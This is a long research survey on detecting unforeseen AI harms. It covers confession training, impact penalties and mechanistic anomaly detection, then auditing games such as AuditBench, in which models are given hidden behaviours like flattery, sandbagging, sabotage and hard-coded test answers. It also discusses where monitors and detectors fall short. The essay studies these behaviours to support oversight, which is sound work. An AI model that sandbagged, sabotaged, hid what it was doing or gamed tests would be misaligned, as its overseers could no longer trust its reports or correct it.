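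Results on one test seemed to get worse with training. The test was for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, and the model was told that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues looked through the missed confessions and found that most were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold. An evaluator would want to know the reason, since a model that is hiding its ability calls for a very different response from one that can't answer.

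OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is good news about deception but less so about coverage, because a model can't confess to something it doesn't recognise as wrong. GPT-N could list every objective the inventor gave it and truthfully report that the design met them all, without mentioning that the design could help someone build a bomb. To disclose this, it would have to treat "don't make it easy to build bombs" as an implicit objective, or mention the danger as a judgement call.

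The reward may not help much with such omissions, because a judge scoring a confession for completeness must notice what is missing. Suppose the judge notices when a plan's subtle side effect is left out 1% of the time, but misunderstands an explanation of it and marks the confession down 5% of the time. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model scores better on average by leaving the side effect out. Developers could change this by giving extra reward for revealing serious problems, at the risk of more false alarms.

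Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about but "not to questions we did not know to ask for". They think the fixed format makes confessions less likely than the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) to reveal what nobody thought to ask about. In an early comparison, monitors that saw the chain of thought often did better than monitors that saw a confession, though confessions helped in some cases. Many of those tests may have put confessions at a disadvantage because they measured whether a hint or a bias had influenced the model, rather than whether it had done something wrong. Confessions also work when the model writes out no reasoning, which could matter if future models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

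OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power and data. The judge doesn't need to know the right answers, so the company could add confessions to all of its reinforcement learning, not only to special safety exercises. A confession comes after the answer, which is early enough if the answer is a plan that still needs approval. If an agent has already carried out the plan, a confession can only help people limit the damage.

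### The harms a forthright AI would leave open

Of the three kinds of harm that Leo Gao distinguished, a forthright AI would help most with side effects that it foresees but doesn't care about. It would tell the inventor about the bomb without waiting for him to ask, if it understood that he would want to know.

An AI that intends harm would have reason to seem forthright while leaving out whatever might get its plan rejected. From the outside, this could look the same as having nothing serious to report. Developers would have to establish that the AI really was forthright, which is at least as hard as establishing that it is honest.

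Unforeseen harm would remain even if an AI were perfectly forthright, because it can't report consequences it hasn't worked out. A specific question might prompt it to calculate that a plan will use up the oxygen, but if nobody asks, it might never do so.

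## Flagging unusual effects without naming them in advance

An evaluator who can't list a plan's harmful effects can compare the plan with something they already trust and investigate any large difference. An *impact measure* compares the world after an AI acts with the world as it would otherwise have been, and penalises the AI for the difference. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* compares how a model produced an output with how it produced outputs that people trust.

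### Penalising change

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a warning from Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects". Designers could penalize each disruption they think of, but in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) doubt that this would work in complex and varied environments, because it takes so much human input.

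A general penalty for change must still let the agent do its job. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a robot that breaks a vase because it is in the way with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only the eggs are necessary. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward instead of forbidding irreversible changes:

total reward = r − β · d

Here r is the reward for the task, d is how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent will still break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

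The simplest choice of d is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. This gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of access over every possible state of the world:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0), summed over all states s in S

In this formula, b is the baseline state, c is the current state, and R(x; y) measures, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1, how easily the agent can get from x to y. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

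Turner and colleagues generalise this from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · [ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ] / [ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]

- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
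- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for slightly less.
- The bottom sum is what the agent could achieve on all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Dividing by it stops the penalty from depending on the units of reward.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The agent never has to pursue the auxiliary goals. They only measure what it could still do.

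### A crate that nobody mentioned

Both groups tested their methods on gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In a simplified version of one, a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per move. A crate blocks its way, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens to the crate. The robot can push the crate down and reach the goal in five moves, but this leaves the crate permanently stuck in a corner. It can instead walk round, push the crate to the right and reach the goal in seven moves.

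Suppose there are four auxiliary goals, each giving a reward of 1 for getting the crate to a particular square: where it started, one square to the right, two squares to the right, or the corner. If we ignore how long each goal would take, the robot can still achieve all four after doing nothing, so the sum in the denominator is 4. Pushing the crate into the corner rules out three of them, so the penalty is 3λ/4. Pushing it right rules out only the corner, because the robot can no longer get above the crate to push it down, so the penalty is λ/4.

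| λ | Short route | Longer route | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | −7 | −1 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the robot ruins the crate. With any λ between 4 and 12, it takes the longer route, and above 12 it doesn't move. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and reducing it until the agent does something useful, which is safer than starting low.

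The example is a little too easy because all four auxiliary goals are about the crate. Turner and colleagues chose theirs at random, and as few as five were enough. They think this works because an agent that can achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others, so a serious accident interferes with many goals at once. But their goals assigned rewards to states of the simulated world, and those states included the crate's position. The designers didn't have to say that the crate mattered, but they did have to include it in the agent's representation of the world, because an effect missing from that representation couldn't change the penalty.

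### What to compare with

The baseline can also give an agent strange incentives. Krakovna and colleagues describe three choices:

- **The starting state.** In a simulated sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating it is irreversible, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt and stop the customer from eating.
- **The world if the agent had never acted.** An agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.
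- **The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This removes both incentives, but it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase too.

To catch delayed effects, a designer can simulate what would happen for some time after each choice. Turner and colleagues found that this matters for an agent that can disable its own off-switch. With their usual settings, disabling the switch counts as a change of only 1 when the simulation looks one step ahead, but 250 when the comparison is with being switched off. Their planning agents looked nine steps ahead. The fusion generator might take years to become a bomb, and to simulate that far ahead, the AI would have to predict the consequence that nobody asked about.

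A more basic objection is that these measures don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Relative reachability penalises only losses, but Turner and colleagues also penalise gains, because an agent that escapes being switched off becomes better able to pursue most goals, which a penalty on losses alone would miss. But cheap, clean power also changes what nearly everyone can do. A penalty strong enough to stop GPT-N from handing over a dangerous design would probably stop it from handing over a safe one too. If the inventor raised the reward for the generator to compensate, the dangerous design might get through as well.

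### Side effects of language-model agents

The gridworld results are now mainly of historical interest. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) notes that impact measures have worked only in fairly simple environments because they require an observable world state. An agent that sends emails and edits files can't observe everything it affects, and nobody can compute an exact Q for it.

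Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the method by replacing each Q with a score from an overseer, such as a smaller language model. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default. The overseers don't need to agree about what the agent should do. The strength of the penalty also changes with experience:

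new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm observed after the latest action, α is the rate of harm that the user will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With η at 0.1 and α at 10%, an action with a harm of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average harm can't exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations to defeat the method. The proof assumes that the default is harmless and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

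The researchers tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations. In one game, an agent with no penalty committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9% and the reward to 49.0. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5. In another experiment, the researchers sometimes told a coding agent to sabotage its work, and weaker models reviewed that work. The share of sabotaged work stayed fairly close to the target, but the agent solved fewer problems.

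These results show that the penalty can work outside gridworlds, but the method no longer avoids listing harms in advance. Each overseer in the game watched for a named kind of problem, such as dishonesty or unfairness, and the harm measure used to adjust λ relied on 13 categories of violation. If nobody recognises a harm after it happens, ℓ stays at zero and λ drifts down. The method also needs a default action that causes no harm. Because it controls an average rate, one catastrophe in a million actions would meet almost any target, and Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes for this reason.

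Another approach is to list what the agent may change and flag everything else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a goal and a set of permitted changes. A program replays the agent's actions and reports any other change, apart from a few bookkeeping exceptions. For example, if a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, the agent may send the reply but not add a comment to the related internal ticket. The designers don't need to predict what an agent might do wrong, because a short list of permissions rules out every other change the tools can make.

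Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change. The second figure overstates how often agents do a job and something extra, because it includes tasks with ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two emails fit the description. On these tasks the agent should ask for clarification, so any change counts as unauthorised, and there is no goal it can fail to meet. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Rates also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6% of runs), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. None of the 11 is among today's strongest models, so current rates may be lower.

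An unauthorised change isn't necessarily harmful, and a thoughtful assistant might well have added the comment to the ticket. Three people who hadn't written the paper reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and their majority judgment matched the program's result on 72 of them. On some other changes they reached no clear majority. A permitted change can also do harm. The program checks which message an agent answered, for example, but not whether answering it was wise. It would not have flagged GPT-N's design, because the inventor had asked for it.

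Many tests of agents don't check for extra changes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes automatic graders that check whether the requested result exists, "not that nothing else changed". An agent that creates the right record and an extra one gets full marks. Unrequested writes appeared to be rare, but measuring them properly would need graders that also confirm that nothing else changed.

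### A good result for an unusual reason

Impact measures assess what an AI does to the world, while mechanistic anomaly detection examines how the AI arrives at an output internally. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed it in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) as a possible solution to the problem of the diamond in the vault.

In a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, ARC's Mark Xu began with ordinary anomaly detection. A factory may not know every way a widget can be faulty, but it knows that the average widget is good. It can measure each widget and hold back any far from average. This doesn't work if a faulty widget has normal measurements. Similarly, a camera can show a normal picture of a diamond after someone has stolen it. Christiano therefore wants to compare the reasons for the picture.

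Let f(x) be some number that summarises a model's output on input x, such as the probability it gives that a plan will leave the diamond visible on camera. Let D be a trusted set of inputs, on which the diamond appears safe only when it really is safe, and let E[f] be the average of f over D. For a new input x*, the deviation to explain is:

f(x*) − E[f]

Suppose the average score is 0.70, and scores vary because some plans use better locks than others. A new plan scores 0.95, which is 0.25 above average. If the plan uses a stronger lock, the reasons that explain the variation in D can account for the extra 0.25. If it instead covers the lens with a photograph, those reasons can't account for the difference, and the detector should flag the plan. A test of the score alone couldn't distinguish these two cases, because the score is 0.95 in both.

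Christiano's example is a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off an unchanged arrangement of atoms, but after the swap it stays the same because the robber built the fake to match. Even an atom-by-atom copy would break the normal explanation, which is that small disturbances don't move the atoms, because the swap is a huge disturbance that happened to leave everything looking the same. Christiano suspects it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason.

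The same method might catch an AI that behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. Xu and Filan discussed an AI that checks the date each morning and plans to attack on day 50. Its training covers only the first 40 days, so an explanation of its good behaviour in training would have to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so a detector could raise the alarm before the attack without knowing what the AI was about to do.

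The fusion generator is a harder case. Tampering makes a stolen diamond look safe, but the generator looks good because it is cheap, small and powerful, which may be exactly why earlier, harmless designs looked good. A detector that examines why the inventor would approve the design might therefore find nothing unusual, even though someone could turn the generator into a bomb. The method seems better suited to catching false appearances than side effects that play no part in how good a plan looks.

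It also needs a precise account of what counts as an explanation, and Christiano said in 2022 that ARC didn't have an adequate one. He didn't expect anyone to prove why a complex model behaves as it does, so he hoped for something weaker than a proof that could still show when the usual reason for its behavior no longer applied.

### Tests on quirky models

Researchers can test simpler detectors without solving that problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer as well as they could if a prompt mentioned Alice or a similar character, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it mentioned Bob or a character like him. The detectors had to identify which way a model was answering from its internal activity.

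The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used hard questions and names that weren't in the trusted set, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar name. Most detectors did worse once the researchers introduced several names for each kind of character, probably because they had been detecting the name itself in the original version.

The researchers measured success with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen Bob example a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice example. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. These are some of the averages across detectors, with the best result in brackets:

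| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
| City populations | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |

Some detectors were perfect on addition, but on city populations even the best detector for Llama was only a little better than guessing. Detectors for Llama also did badly on several other tasks. On some of those, Llama had never learned to imitate Bob, so there was nothing to detect, but it had learned to imitate him on populations and sentiment. The population questions were also flawed because the correct answers for Alice were all "true" in the easy set and all "false" in the hard one. That may have made the detectors less accurate, although they did well on Mistral despite it.

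No detector was effective across all models and tasks. Some detectors used unlabelled test examples as well as the trusted set, and the best of these averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Among detectors that used only trusted examples, the best averages were 0.852 and 0.762. The lower figures are more relevant to a serious harm, which a detector would need to catch the first time it happened.

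Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher. Their exploratory experiments used small models with simple, artificial quirks, and they warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance. We also can't learn much about Christiano's full proposal from these tests, because the detectors look for statistically unusual activity and don't explain anything.

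### Critics and the state of the programme

The Alignment Research Center refers readers to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, who used to work there. He questions whether "the usual reason" has a clear meaning in a new situation. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI saves the diamond by building its own swarm. The diamond is still there, but nothing like this happened in the trusted set. Matolcsi can't see how to flag tampering with the cameras without also flagging this defence. He suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill could set off false alarms, while his former colleagues expect that it would take something stranger.

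A broader definition of the usual reason would reduce false alarms, but a treacherous AI could then go unflagged. If it cooperates in training to gain power later, and then attacks to gain power now, it has arguably acted for the same reason throughout.

One idea for separating tampering from honest defence assumes that tampering is fragile. If an AI fools two cameras and you remove half of its actions, one camera may show a diamond while the other shows an empty stand. Removing half of an honest defence may let the diamond disappear, but both cameras should still agree. Matolcsi finds this clever but incomplete. An AI could hire people to do all the tampering, so that removing the instruction to hire them would leave both cameras untouched and in agreement. And if a robber is attacking the cameras too, half of an honest defence may protect only one of them, and the AI would wrongly appear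 to have tampered.

His most serious worry is that nobody knows what a working algorithm would look like, and ARC's more recent writing largely supports this worry. In a 2026 overview published by ARC, one of its researchers, speaking for himself, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He writes that nobody has turned the hope into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture" and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner".

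ARC has moved to a more concrete problem. Its *Competing with sampling* explains that since 2025 it has concentrated on understanding a neural network's outputs better than random sampling allows. ARC hopes to analyse a model itself to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. That would still help with consequences nobody has observed, but someone would first have to define what counts as a catastrophe.

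Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He still believes that explanations could let developers train models on the causes of good results as well as the results themselves. But ARC has done little on this recently, because he thinks the main difficulty will probably be finding explanations at all. In the comments on Matolcsi's posts, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that in 2026 it had much clearer answers to most of the questions raised there than it did in 2025, though perhaps not more comforting answers.

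### What the comparison can't settle

Both methods need a reference that somebody has good reason to trust, and any harm already present in the reference looks normal. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it went back to a version that its chief executive also considered too sycophantic. A comparison with that version could have shown that the update was worse, but not that the older model flattered people too. To check the reference, evaluators must again decide what to ask, so they can miss harms there as well.

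People can check simple cases more thoroughly than complicated ones, so a carefully checked reference will tend to be simple. But evaluators most need help with complicated or new plans, which will differ from the reference even when they are harmless. Xu called the problem of separating good novelty from bad "in some sense, the heart of the issue". The problem is easier when new cases are of the same kind as the old ones. If a detector is trained on a million trusted examples and flags only what none of them contained, it should raise a false alarm on roughly one new case in a million. This estimate no longer holds when the world changes. For example, a detector trained only on data from before 2024 might treat the new year as an anomaly.

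Someone also has to decide what each flag means. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. If it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it raises 5,085 flags, of which only 90 are correct. An auditing agent could help investigate them, but it might need to ask many of the questions that the detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some flags are much easier to interpret than others. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, each flag identifies the object that the agent changed and the permission it lacked, so the user can often judge it quickly. Even so, when agents had to ask for confirmation first, three models made 52–71% fewer unauthorised changes, but their task completion rates fell by 13–17 percentage points. A flag for unusual internal activity might come with no description. Wentworth's inventor would learn only that something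 about his generator was abnormal, and he would already expect that of a machine that produced cheap fusion power in a garage.

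## Searching for unexpected behaviour and estimating what was missed

When a detector raises an unexplained flag, someone still has to investigate, perhaps with no particular suspicion. AI companies are in this position whenever they prepare to release a model. They can test for known faults, such as sycophancy, but they also want to find out what else the model does.

An auditor can search for unexpected behaviour without starting from a hypothesis. The auditor talks to the model in many different settings, looks for anything odd, guesses at a pattern behind it and tests the guess. The auditor is still asking questions, but chooses each one based on earlier answers, so the audit can find behaviour that nobody would have listed at the start. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment in roughly this way, by following up on a model's low rating of its own alignment.

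### Auditing games

If an audit finds nothing, the model may be fine or the auditors may have missed something. To learn which is more likely, researchers can hide a problem in a model and see whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues called this an *auditing game*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams who didn't know the goal to investigate, and three of the teams found it.

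People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three agents:

- An investigator played the same game as the human teams. It won 13% of the time by itself, often because it fixated on an early guess, and 42% when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings.
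- An evaluation builder wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its test could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations at once, looking for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Anthropic had also used the game while developing the investigator, so 42% may overstate its ability. A commenter on LessWrong was more worried about which behaviours the agents had missed. These included deliberately doing poor research and writing code that only appears to solve a problem, which the commenter considered among the most dangerous behaviours on the list. Ten behaviours are too few to show whether the agents tend to miss the more dangerous ones, but an average success rate would hide such a tendency.

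Audits can also wrongly flag a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's actual release procedure on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three that were trying to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the result supports only a claim about overt sabotage. With only two benign models, the test also provides little evidence about false alarms, since a procedure that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

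### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran auditing games on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and made four versions of each, or 56 models in all. Some models flatter every user, invent citations about AI safety, or subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. Others give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally, or grow increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. None of the models readily discloses its behaviour, so an auditor will usually learn nothing by asking.

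The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and works as follows:

1. It receives an instruction to find the planted behaviour, but no description of it.
2. It chats with the model. It can set the model's background instructions, send messages and continue a conversation for as long as it likes.
3. It writes its observations in a research log and keeps a separate list of behaviours that might explain them.
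4. It tests these ideas with more prompts, or with an extra tool if the researchers have provided one.
5. After writing 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), it cuts its list to ten guesses.
6. Another model compares the guesses with the true behaviour. The audit succeeds if any of the ten matches.

The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. That makes 896 audits per set, enough to compare tools fairly precisely.

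Three of the tools get the model to produce text in unusual ways. In text completion, the model continues a passage that isn't laid out as a conversation. In user sampling, it writes what a user might say next. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. The researchers offered each tool in a plain version, where the agent wrote its own prompts, and an automated version, where a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned the results together.

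| What the agent had | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and the plain version of any of these | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |

The plain tools were no better than chat, so the improvement came from trying many different prompts. For example, an agent auditing the model that praises Anthropic's researchers sees nothing unusual unless it mentions Anthropic, which it has no reason to do. But when the second model had that model write users' messages in many different contexts, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of two versions of the model,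 but it rarely did so with chat alone.

Allowing ten guesses is generous. An agent that listed ten common faults without talking to the model would sometimes be right, since flattery and deferring to users are among the 14. In a real audit nobody knows the answer, so someone would have to investigate all ten guesses, and at least nine might be wrong.

Running the agent more often would also help less than the average suggests, because its success depended heavily on the behaviour. With chat alone, it found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits, but deference to users in only 17 of 64. If every audit had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five audits would find the behaviour 89% of the time, but repeating audits helps much less with behaviours the agent hardly ever finds.

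How the models were trained also made a large difference. Automated text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it. On the hardest quarter of models, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. Nobody knows which of these groups a real model with an accidental fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore advise testing auditing tools on many kinds of model.

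### Where an open-ended search starts

Petri is an auditing agent that turns a short starting scenario into a long conversation with the model being investigated. AuditBench ran each of the 106 scenarios that come with Petri three times per model. It kept the 50 conversations that a judge had scored as most concerning or bizarre, and let its own agent read the summaries.

Agents with these summaries did slightly worse than agents with chat alone, but they succeeded on different behaviours. They found deference to users in 41 audits, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, probably because Petri holds longer conversations. They found the concern for animals in only 37 audits, compared with 60.

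Petri's default scenarios mostly give a model a chance to commit serious sabotage, and their designers didn't intend them to cover every kind of fault. A model that is too fond of animals may have little opportunity to show it in a story about sabotage. Petri can take a conversation anywhere, but the starting point affects what it is likely to find. The list of scenarios is therefore partly a list of checks, with gaps of its own. Auditors can write more scenarios, but they will tend to write about dangers somebody has already thought of.

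### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined what each tool produced without an agent. Some tools revealed clear evidence of a behaviour but still didn't help the agent find it. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. When the agent could prefill the model's reply, it tended to start with words the model would probably have produced anyway.

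Tools could also distract the auditing agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which agents without the summaries almost never asked about. The worst tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest. Models altered this way often confessed to faults they didn't have, the agents pursued these false leads, and only 22.3% of audits succeeded.

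In other cases the agent saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool for reading its internal activity pointed to the format of inputs and outputs in programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never discovered the cheating.

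Sheshadri and colleagues observe that an auditor can easily check a guess against the evidence but has difficulty finding the right guess among so many possibilities. This complicates the hope that people need not think of every danger themselves if a critic can point out the right one. In these audits, the agent had the relevant facts, mixed with many irrelevant ones, but had not identified the question they answered. Today's best models are far more capable than Haiku 4.5, and better agents will probably narrow the gap, but they will also have to audit more capable models.

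### Known behaviour, unknown circumstances

Sometimes an auditor knows what behaviour to look for but not what brings it out. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes how Transluce, a research organisation, trains agents to write prompts that produce a behaviour defined in a rubric. One agent wrote a message in the voice of a depressed user that led a Qwen model to recommend self-harm, which the model rarely does.

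Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, try to avoid the search. They train the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, but allow the training to change only a small, random share of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some circumstances should need only a nudge to show it everywhere, while other models must learn it from scratch. The researchers measure this with a ratio:

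R = e(p) / e(1)

Here e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training with a fraction p of the parameters free to change, and e(1) is the same measure with all of them free. A high R at a small p suggests that the model already had the behaviour. If p is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears.

One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. The researchers saw no sign of this on their ordinary test prompts, but an earlier, very large search had found prompts that trigger it. With 5% of the parameters free to change, R was 0.64 for these false claims. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the earlier search had triggered.

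This could save an auditor a lot of guesswork about when a behaviour occurs, but it requires examples of the behaviour. The examples need not match exactly: the method picked out an AuditBench model that is sceptical of AI legislation, using examples of dismissing safety checks inside companies and calling for rapid deployment. It isn't clear how loose the match can be, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method also doesn't reveal the circumstances, so a developer might learn that a model sometimes lies about running code without learning when.

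Transluce's longer-term plan, which Steinhardt (2026) describes in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, is to train a model on the results of many experiments so that it can answer questions about another model's behaviour. One of his example questions is whether and how a model treats users differently once it infers something about their identity. That question is broad enough to reveal the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers even if nobody had thought of Anthropic. But the trained model would still be answering questions that occurred to its users.

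### Turning internal activity into text

Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into words and look for anything unexpected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which consist of two models. One receives the numbers that represent the target model's internal activity at some point and describes them in ordinary English. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. The two train together and earn a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is, so nobody has to label what the numbers mean.

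Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An auditor reading only Claude's answers would have had to suspect this and then find a way to check it, but the descriptions can reveal it to an auditor who isn't looking for it. In a separate test on a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents did better with these descriptions than without them.

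This has become more urgent because models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He gives this and similar developments as the first reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that can help within 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors based on text readouts in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

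A good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is true. Suppose the two models came to use "safe" to mean dangerous and "dangerous" to mean safe. The second model would still reconstruct the numbers perfectly, but a human reader would be misled. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that for this reason no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader can tell true accounts from false ones. Such a reversal seems unlikely, because both models start as copies of a model already trained on English. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) raises the more realistic worry that a description may add false details. Training does nothing to discourage these details if they don't affect the reconstruction.

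Descriptions can also leave things out. Denamganaï looked at whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A simple classifier could detect this from the model's internal activity, but monitors that read the descriptions recovered little of that information. More training isn't a reliable fix. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that performance on every auditing task improved early in training, but further training made some results worse. They did find ways to reduce the number of false claims.

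Auditors can also compare a model's individual neurons with those of the version it came from. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that this helps an auditor find behaviours that later training added. The comparison requires a trusted earlier version, much as mechanistic anomaly detection requires trusted examples.

These methods can reveal only what the model represents in some form. A readout might mention the bomb before the inventor thought of it, but only if GPT-N represented it.

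### The trouble with planted behaviours

Success rates from auditing games have a basic limitation as evidence about coverage, because researchers have to think of a behaviour before they can plant it. They tend to choose behaviours that people in AI safety already discuss, and the auditing agent was presumably trained on many of the same discussions. When it guesses that a model flatters users or resists regulation, it may be drawing on the same ideas as the researchers. An agent with a 58% success rate on such behaviours could still find almost none of the behaviours that nobody has imagined.

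Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training could be more diffuse.

But audits have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic credits its red-teaming agent with uncovering Claude 4's "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift towards effusive talk of unity and gratitude. Evaluators probably would not have thought to include this in a list of likely faults.

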